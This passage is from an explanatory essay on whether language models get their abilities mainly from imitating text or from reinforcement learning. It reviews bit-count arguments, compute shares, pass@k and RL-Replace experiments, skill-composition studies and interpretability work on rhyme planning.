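Byrnes also cites a different kind of evidence, the chains of thought that models write. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer and does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so he would expect heavy RL to push the text toward whatever private shorthand earned the most reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy once joked that RL has been done properly when models stop thinking in English. In 2026, models' chains of thought were sometimes odd but still recognisably language, so Byrnes concludes that RL has not changed the models very much.

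However, a model's text may stay readable even when its internal computation is new. A mathematician can write down an original idea in familiar words, and readers can't tell from those words how she found it. Similarly, a model may learn better ways to judge which approaches are promising while still writing ordinary sentences. It may also keep using ordinary language because it is efficient for carrying intermediate results from one step to the next.

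Byrnes accepts that RL can add some new ideas without making the text unreadable, but he rules out a total transformation. He compares the model to a teenager who takes her first class in number theory and, many years later, works at the frontier of the subject. Her adult notes would mean nothing to her younger self, even the parts written in words. People can still follow what models write, so he thinks RL has changed the models much less than those years of study changed her.

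This seems right, but it is evidence only about very large changes. A moderate change could matter a great deal and still leave the text readable. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in late 2025 that chains of thought would stay readable for some time because models get most of their ability from imitation. Either readability or imitation can be used as evidence for the other, but using both arguments together would count the same evidence twice.

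Byrnes's other indirect evidence is that AI companies still pay for material to imitate, particularly reasoning written out by experts. He cites an estimate that each large company spends 10 to 15 billion dollars a year on data, but that sum also covers RL environments, and he could not find the breakdown. Spending may be moving away from imitation. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that Scale AI, a data company that works for DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was by then working mostly on RL. A company's data budget also reflects what it expects to gain from buying more data, and its model's existing skills may have come from quite different sources.

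### Why so few bits can do so much

If the number of bits decided how much a model learned, RL would hardly be worth the electricity. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, pointed out in July 2026 that RL in fact works startlingly fast. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes gives strong gains in ten. Ten updates of pretraining achieve practically nothing. (An RL update draws on many long attempts, so ten of them are less cheap than they sound.)

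Millidge reports that training a model to imitate its own successful solutions works less well than RL. Judged by the amount of signal, imitation should easily do better, because it supplies a signal at every token on the same kind of text. The result shows that a denser signal is not automatically better, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because RL also learns from failed attempts, which this kind of imitation discards.

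Millidge's explanation is that the two methods give the model different kinds of information. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every token, including whether the writer put "so" or "therefore", and nearly all of that information is irrelevant to whether a solution works. RL's single bit records only whether it worked. Words that make no difference appear in both successes and failures, so their updates tend to cancel over many attempts, and the updates that remain push the model toward success. In his terms, pretraining provides far more information, but RL has a much higher signal-to-noise ratio.

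The gap between pretraining and RL narrows if only some of the information from pretraining is relevant to the task. If one bit in a thousand is relevant, pretraining still supplies 0.003 useful bits per token, thirty times as much as RL on attempts of 10,000 tokens. The two would be equal if about one bit in 30,000 were relevant, or one in three million for attempts of a million tokens. Nobody has measured the relevant fraction, but it could be that small for a narrow task such as fixing bugs in one programming language, since so much of the internet is about something else.

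A reader of Byrnes's July 2026 essay raised the related objection that pretraining teaches a model billions of facts, such as which pastry a particular Norwegian bakery is known for, whereas RL may mostly adjust general reasoning, goals and habits. These can take very few bits to specify. The reader could write a complete RL algorithm in 500 lines of code, or roughly 160,000 bits, compared with the 3 × 10¹³ bits that Ord's figures allow for GPT-4's pretraining. A change of that size could be a negligible share of the total bits and still affect everything the model does.

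Byrnes largely agreed, but he did not think a model's goals come only from RL, because a base model already learns goal-like habits from human text, and access to tools can turn these into goal-directed action.

Millidge thinks the arithmetic behind the count is correct. In his view, RL can succeed when the base model needs only a small number of bits of change, but it could not teach a model language from scratch. He thinks this is why developers increasingly add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by ordinary prediction from text resembling the later tasks, so that some of its attempts succeed when RL begins. The limit is also consistent with earlier RL programs that learned Atari games from scratch, which needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from reward, including how to see.

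So Millidge's objection leaves Byrnes's claim about origins mostly intact, and Byrnes says he finds no contradiction between the two. But the objection does undermine any inference that training adds little ability because it supplies few bits of information.

Ord had reached a similar view, that RL's low information rate limits a model's breadth but not its depth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at the games they trained on, but one that could beat anybody at Go could not have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining taught GPT-3 and GPT-4 many things nobody had set out to teach them, and Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes over from pretraining. Millidge adds that pretraining may only appear to generalise much further than RL, because predicting all human writing includes practice at a huge variety of tasks.

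### The share of compute

Some people object to the whole picture, arguing that RL now takes up a large share of training. The exact share is hard to determine. For R1-Zero, an early 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek-AI's later report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), attributes much of that model's performance to larger post-training compute. For the leading American companies, there are only guesses. Byrnes mentions 20%, a figure from a reader who had asked a chatbot, and says the share could be more than half for all he knows.

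The highest figures come from the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, post-training the model used more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of all compute to "additional training and RL", a category that includes more than RL. Both models are specialised for coding. Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, which another company had already trained, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about general models trained from scratch.

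There is no settled definition of RL's share of training compute, which can be measured in arithmetic operations or in chip time. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that pretraining runs chips at 15–35% of their peak speed and RL at only 5–20%, because RL spends so much of its time generating text. If RL accounts for 20% of the arithmetic operations, and the chips run at 10% of peak for RL and 25% for pretraining, RL takes 38% of the chip time.

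However it is calculated, the split in spending between pretraining and RL does not measure how much of a model's ability comes from each. A company that spends sensibly divides its money so that another dollar would bring the same gain in either stage, so the split depends on the gain from the next dollar rather than the total gain from all the earlier ones. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. If the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a common rough figure, then ten times the compute removes only 11% of it. A company may well prefer to spend that money on RL, even though the model still relies on what it learned in pretraining.

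In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off on small language models that learned chess. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then applied RL on puzzles with known solutions. As the total budget for a model with 20 million weights grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. But a model's loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well it would play after RL, and models that had seen more human games also improved faster under RL. The two stages therefore multiply each other's effects, so there is no natural way to divide the final skill between them.

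The best share of training compute for RL does not necessarily keep rising with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which pretraining gets the largest share, and RL's share first grows with the budget and then shrinks. That model describes a simplified learner, and Shen and colleagues' chess models are tiny, so neither result settles the best split for a frontier model.

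There is better evidence that RL contributes a lot in practice. Analysts at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, a year and a half of progress, including most of the gains that made reasoning models famous, came from post-training, with hardly any change in what the models learned from pretraining.

Some of that progress came from letting models write more before they answered. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when the model is answering takes 10,000 times more RL compute. He argues that RL compute could grow so quickly only because it started very small, and that such increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replied that the data on RL scaling are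 thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

### Which kind of "mostly"?

The count is good evidence that most of the information in an LLM's weights came from text it learned to imitate. Ord's estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and imitation would still have contributed more than RL. The count also supports Patel's argument that RL on language models needs imitation to get started.

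But "mostly powered by" can also mean that a model without RL would keep most of its useful ability, and the bit count doesn't measure that. In Byrnes's example, RLVR accounts for only 10 of the 332 bits, yet he accepts that the model would be practically useless without them.

The 10-bit count also doesn't show what RL changed in the model. RL might have made the model choose a method it already knew, or joined familiar steps into a method that the base model would never have found. Both changes could raise the success rate by the same amount, and the bit count would then be the same.

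## What does reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model's reasoning?

Researchers try to distinguish these two kinds of change by testing the same model before and after RLVR. If the earlier version can already find the solutions, given enough attempts or a small nudge, RL mostly made the model choose them more often. Several well-known experiments suggest that this is what happens. Others suggest that the result depends on how developers run the RL and on what counts as a new ability.

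### One update, step by step

Suppose a model is training on a problem whose answer is 73. It writes eight solutions, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities, so the solutions differ. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is 73 and 0 otherwise. Say two of the eight are right.

The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each solution with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

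A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the solution's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. With two successes in eight, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes every token of the correct solutions more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It has no information about which line of a solution mattered. The updated model then writes solutions to other problems.

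Correct solutions are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If only one solution in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the problem has no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model has most to learn from these problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 0.8%. Imitation can still train the model on such problems, because a written solution provides a target for every token even if the model would never have found it.

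A model can learn to solve a problem it always fails, because reinforcement learning on easier problems changes the same weights it uses for the harder one. Most of the disagreement is about how far the gains from easier problems extend to harder ones.

### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

To measure what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it does reliably, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with success rate p, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

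1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. This gives the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. If, after RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

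Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in model after model. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions that had been through RLVR. The RL versions won at small k, and the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. The results were similar for programming and for geometry problems with pictures, though there the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B itself and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on:

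| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 RL updates | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 RL updates | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 RL updates | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also listed which problems each model could solve. The base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

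Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. Leaving aside one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the other six. Programming is a better check because a program that passes all its tests is almost never a lucky guess. Base models caught up with the RL-trained models there too.

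Their other evidence is weaker. They measured how probable the RL model's solutions to two AIME problems were under the base model, averaged over all the tokens, and found the solutions quite ordinary by this measure. But an average can hide a decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model would raise the perplexity, the usual measure of average improbability, by only 1.4%.

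In these experiments, RL made models better at finding solutions they could already find, but *distillation*, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every k.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar test on an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights. After RL, the model solved 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved about 24% of them on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of a short RL run was better formatting, while longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

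### Getting better answers without training

If RL mainly makes likely answers more likely, then sampling differently from the base model could give much of the same benefit. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed the sampling by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. An answer that was twice as probable as another then comes up sixteen times as often.

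Low-temperature sampling, a simpler way to favour likely text, applies the power to one token at a time, which can give quite different results. Suppose opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the openings raises this to 69%. Power sampling, as Karan and Du call it, would instead square the probabilities of the complete answers. This gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A comes up 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours openings whose probability is concentrated in a few answers.

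No computer can list every possible answer, so the program approximates. It cuts a draft at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and tends to keep whichever version the model assigns a higher probability. It repeats these steps many times, which takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, while RL with GRPO raised it to 78.5%. On a programming test, power sampling beat the RL model, which had trained only on mathematics, by 57.3% to 53.7%. However, plain low-temperature sampling raised the MATH-500 score to 69.0%, achieving two-thirds of the gain from RL, so much of RL's apparent benefit on this test came from drawing tokens less randomly.

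Sharpening also lacks the information RLVR has about which answers are correct. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power would turn the 70% for "Canberra" in the earlier example into 97%. If 70% of writers had said "Sydney", the model would give that wrong answer 97% of the time. A checker can reward the correct answer even when it is less popular, provided the model sometimes gives it.

### Knowing when to use which step

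Byrnes takes his preferred picture of RLVR from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025). A long chain of thought contains recognisable moves, such as checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal or backing out of a dead end. People make these moves in writing, so a base model can learn them by imitation. It may still be bad at judging when to continue and when to start again, which Byrnes thinks is hard to learn from text.

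Venhoff and colleagues tested the idea by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of move, based on the model's internal activity. For each kind, they looked for a steering vector, a fixed pattern that makes the base model perform that move when added to its internal activity. They then had the base model write, and wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's activity to choose which vector to add.

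For four models trained by RL alone, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between base model and reasoning model while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. Adding a random vector from the set recovered just 20–28%, and adding meaningless vectors made the base model worse. For four models trained by distillation, the hybrid recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use the moves it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

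This fits the results on distillation by Yue and colleagues, but it does not quite separate "how" from "when". The team fitted the vectors by making the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, so some of what RL taught may have got into the vectors. The 76% average also combines different results for small and large models. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest RL models, but 50% and 60% for those with 7 and 32 billion weights. A good part of what RL did for the larger models on harder problems is therefore still unexplained.

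### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

These experiments used different models, tests and limits on answer length, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested several of the explanations on the same model and problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, without any fine-tuning first, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then intervened in the base model's writing in various ways and measured how much of this gain each intervention recovered.

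The paper's most successful method, RL-Replace, runs both models on the same text. When both have the same most likely next token, the base model samples the token as usual. When they differ, the program inserts the RL model's token instead. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain.

| What the base model did | pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote unaided | 10.00% | 0% |
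| Used power sampling at selected positions | 9.84% | none |
| Began with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Began with "Alright" and took its own likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.74% | 51% |
| Took the RL model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Inserted "Wait" at points fixed by a rule | 4.48% | negative |

The opening word matters because the RL model nearly always starts with "Alright, I have this problem...", whereas the base model often starts calculating immediately. Imitation probably explains the effect. People who open a passage this way are more likely to think aloud and check their work, so a base model given the same opening word is likely to continue with careful working. A single word can supply a third of the gain, which is strong evidence that some of what RL adds was already in the base model.

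Power sampling did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in Karan and Du's. The full method did improve results on the easier MATH-500, but across three models the gains were only 18–27% of those from RL. One reason for the worse results is that Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a base model that already sampled at a fairly low temperature. Another is that AIME solutions are long. With power sampling, 22% of the responses ended without a final answer, up from 12%, and more of them got stuck repeating themselves. So sharpening can replace a lot of RL on problems that a model already solves more often than not, but very little on problems that it usually fails.

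The RL model also writes "Wait" nearly six times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, and people often take such words as a sign of reflection. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" more often made it much worse, so a simple rule can't copy whatever RL taught the model about reflection. In one version, all 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong. When RL-Replace solved problems the base model had always failed, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2–3% involved pause words like "Wait".

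The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent means that the base model took about 250 tokens from the RL model in each, more than the "a few decisions" of the paper's subtitle implies. Those tokens also changed everything that came after them, and the responses grew to almost twice the base model's usual length. An amateur chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in twenty-five, always when it made a difference, would play far above her own level, but this would not show that she already had a grandmaster's skill. The 90.5% figure shows that RL changed the model's preferences in few places, but not how hard it was to learn the right choices there. The fourth row of the table suggests that the choice itself matters, because the base model's own preferred tokens at the same positions recovered much less.

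Zhang and colleagues also repeated the pass@k comparison, with 256 attempts at each problem:

| Model | Base | RL | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

As Yue and colleagues had found, the base model caught up with the RL model. But the mixture of the two solved more problems than either, although for the 4-billion model its lead over the base model could be chance. This weakens one reading of the earlier result. An RL model's pass@256 can be poor because the model has become repetitive, even if it has learned choices that would help on hard problems. Over 16 responses to the same problem, the RL model used only 3.2 different openings on average, the base model 15.6 and the mixture 9.7. (More varied answers also give a model more chances of a lucky guess, which may account for a little of the mixture's lead.)

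### Teaching the model something it can't yet do

Cai and colleagues looked for a way past the point where every attempt fails. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. A stronger teacher model then wrote solutions to twenty problems near that boundary. The student model imitated these solutions and practised with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole cycle three times.

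Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, this curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 problems. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they could solve before.

Despite the paper's title, this is not evidence about RL alone, since imitation of the teacher supplied the first successes. It does suggest that very little imitation can be enough to let RL start on a harder class of problem. The scores also call for some caution, because Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 problems in 256 attempts before training, whereas the base version in Zhang and colleagues' tests solved 68% of problems from the same contest. The difference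 probably comes from the prompt, the permitted length or other test settings. A model's measured "boundary" depends partly on how it is tested, and the model may have been able to solve some of the 226 problems before training.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) asked in *Select and Improve* whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. To control exactly what the model knew beforehand, they invented an arithmetic in which made-up symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number, and in others it had to work out the starting number from the result. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on worked solutions that went forwards, backwards, or in a direction chosen at random, and then trained it with RL on longer problems.

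Models fine-tuned on only one method levelled off at about 50–60%, because RL perfected that method and never produced the other. The model fine-tuned on both methods reached at least 95%. Its fine-tuning examples had paired methods with problems at random, so it learned which method suits which problem through RL. RL also reduced the model's mistakes within each method on problems of six to nine steps, although its fine-tuning examples had at most five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge.

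Results on combinations are mixed, and the training problems seem to explain much of the difference. *OMEGA* (2025) describes experiments in which models practised two mathematical skills separately, with no problem that needed both. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem required the two together, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead describes training on pairs of problems chained together, so that the answer to the first is needed for the second. The models then took a test with chains of three:

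| Weights in the model | RL on single problems | RL on chained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they measure reliability, not whether the base model could ever have solved such chains. But they show that practice in combining two things carries over to combining three.

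Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this in more detail with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Each solution has a structure of smaller calculations inside larger ones. After RL, a model could use operations it already knew to solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures it had not seen in training. It learned balanced structures first and remained unreliable on some deeply nested ones.

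### Twenty steps in a row

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, makes the boldest claim for RL. It reports that sufficiently long training lets a model solve problems on which its base model fails "regardless of the number of attempts", and concludes that RL can discover solution paths entirely absent from the base model. Byrnes is open to this but doesn't think the paper proved it. Its graphs stop at 256 attempts, and the problems seem to need long answers with many steps.

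The twenty-step problem from the previous section shows why length matters. Raising the success rate per step from 10% to 95% increased the overall success rate from one in 10²⁰ to 36%. At a million attempts per second, the base model would need about three million years to succeed once. On a pass@256 test, the score would jump from zero to practically 100%, as it would if the model had discovered something completely new.

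RL could not achieve this by practising on the twenty-step problem alone, because every group of attempts would fail. But shorter problems that use the same kinds of step could get it there:

| Success per step | 2-step problem | 5-step problem | 20-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% | 10⁻¹⁸% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 36% |

At 10% per step, two-step problems already produce an occasional success. Once the model reaches 50%, it can start to learn from five-step problems, and at 80% it sometimes solves the twenty-step problem itself. At no point does anyone have to show it a complete solution. (Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, and a model that can notice and undo its mistakes needs less accuracy at each step.)

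Byrnes says the result is not a new ability, since he would not call raising a probability from 10% to 95% a "genuinely new solution pathway". In everyday speech we would call it a new ability, because we wouldn't say that a student who gets each line of a long calculation right one time in ten can do the calculation. The base model gives every solution some probability, so giving this one some probability doesn't show that it could already solve the problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program typing random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof, so they restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts. By that standard, RL does add the ability to solve the twenty-step problem.

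RL might teach a model to combine steps it already had, or it might teach the model new steps. To tell which, a researcher could give the base model the first part of a correct solution and measure the probability it assigns to the next step. If every step is reasonably probable given the earlier ones, the model learned the steps through imitation, and RL made it combine them reliably. If some step is still extremely improbable, the model must have found it elsewhere during RL or built it up from something simpler. Most of the evidence so far is for new combinations. These could still let a model solve problems that nobody has ever solved, as long as the solution consists of steps that are fairly likely given human writing.

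### From small open models to the leading ones

None of the models in these experiments has more than about 32 billion weights, and many have fewer than 10 billion. Many of the RL runs were also short. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 450 updates and tested an existing programming model of the same size that had received 832. Nearly all the problems were mathematics or short programming exercises with one checked answer at the end. An agent that spends hours on a software project gets new information as it runs its code and reads the error messages. Yue and colleagues suggested that this kind of training might take models beyond what their base models can do.

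Model size could change the result in either direction. A larger base model has learned more from text, so RL has more to select from. It also succeeds more often at hard problems, so fewer groups of attempts fail completely and RL can learn from harder problems. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, better timing explained the large models' gains on hard problems least well, which is a reason not to assume that the leading models work like a 4-billion-parameter one.

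Outsiders can't settle this by running the same tests, because the leading companies publish neither their base models nor the details of their RL. Newer base models also make the comparison harder to interpret, because their pretraining text may include chains of thought by earlier models trained with RL. A base model could learn from that text what the earlier models learned through RL, such as writing "Alright" and checking its work. In a pass@k test, those skills would count as the base model's, but by Byrnes's rule, which classifies a skill by how it was first learned, they should count as RL.

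## Do language models plan and build models of the world?

An imitator can in principle learn to plan, as the chess example showed, and the same could happen with ordinary text. The author of a detective novel usually knows who the murderer is before she writes the first clue. A network would predict her text better if it identified a likely murderer early and used that guess to predict the clues. It might then also choose the ending first when writing its own stories.

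A language model's output alone doesn't show whether it plans. Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice* that an agent that turns left at a junction may have compared two routes, repeated a stored response or followed a simple local rule. Sion separates three claims that people often confuse: that a system holds information about the future, that it works this information out at the time, and that the information affects its choice. For model-based planning, all three must be true, and the system must also compare the consequences of different actions.

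### Can an imitator predict what will happen?

When Sutton objected that LLMs can't predict what will happen, Patel replied that you can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton said that this is an answer to a question and not a real prediction, because the model isn't surprised and doesn't change if the user says something else. Patel pointed out that models do change course within a chain of thought, such as when they notice that an approach is failing. He added that next-token prediction consists of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, something for the model to say, and not the world's response to what it says.

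That is true of a model's own words when it is in use, but much less true of pretraining. In a log of a programmer's commands and the computer's replies, as in the results section of a paper, the model has to predict what happened, and here it happened because of somebody's actions. (The log may leave out something the programmer knew, so the model can still draw the wrong lesson, as with the prize and the frog.)

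In effect, Sutton requires a world model to predict consequences and to correct itself when they turn out differently. An LLM with fixed weights corrects itself only within its current input. This is the problem of continual learning again, and it doesn't show that the LLM has no world model, since something can represent the world without updating, as a printed map does.

### Choosing the rhyme first

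The best-known evidence of planning inside an LLM comes from an Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

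To check, they built a second network that approximates the model's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led the model to write "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The team then altered this activity in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, because the "rabbit" features also promoted comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model tended to end the line with "green", but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first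 line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

So the model could choose a word several words in advance and write towards it, although nobody had trained it specifically to do this. It is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model hadn't planned or because their method missed the plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the paper presents the successes. Although features for two candidate words were active at once, the experiment does not show that the model worked out a line for each and chose the better one.

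Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a different method to repeat the test on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to turn the words back into activity. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited description back into activity and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

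### A chosen word or a sound to match

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so they have looked for rhyme planning in open models. In the largest study, *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They measured how a model's activity differs between lines that end in, say, "-ick" and lines that end in "-ain", then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a couplet's first line. In most models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as the model normally rhymes.

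Maar and colleagues then tested whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. They deleted the first line, which set the rhyme, and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning and found less of it. They require the model to have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write both that word and earlier words that fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant" next. Of five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably wrote "an" where it should. Suppressing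 the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting them corrected many of the mistakes.

Couplets were harder, though Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in the larger models about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. Typically, the model wrote most of the line with little planning, then, near the end, looked back at the first line to pick up the sound.

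Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. They studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the biggest model of each family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, up to 63% of the time. In the other models, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line, and the activity at the line break had almost no effect.

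Most of the models in Maar and colleagues' study also responded clearly only when the team intervened on that last word. An intervention there may only change which sound the model has to match, much as editing the prompt would. That differs from changing a target word the model selected itself, such as "rabbit", because the first line sets the sound. The deletion test still shows that even small models prepare for a rhyme a little in advance. There is good evidence that Claude chooses a particular word a whole line ahead, but much less evidence that most open models do.

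Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model does not anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", it incurs a small penalty, but the training text then supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. In RL, the model has to continue from its own mistake, so it may learn to plan further ahead. None of these studies tested this directly. Maar and colleagues did find stronger planning in models that were trained further to follow instructions, but that training normally includes imitation as well as RL.

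### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Planning also requires a model of what actions lead to, and accurate prediction does not guarantee one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

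Newton's law explains such orbits by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

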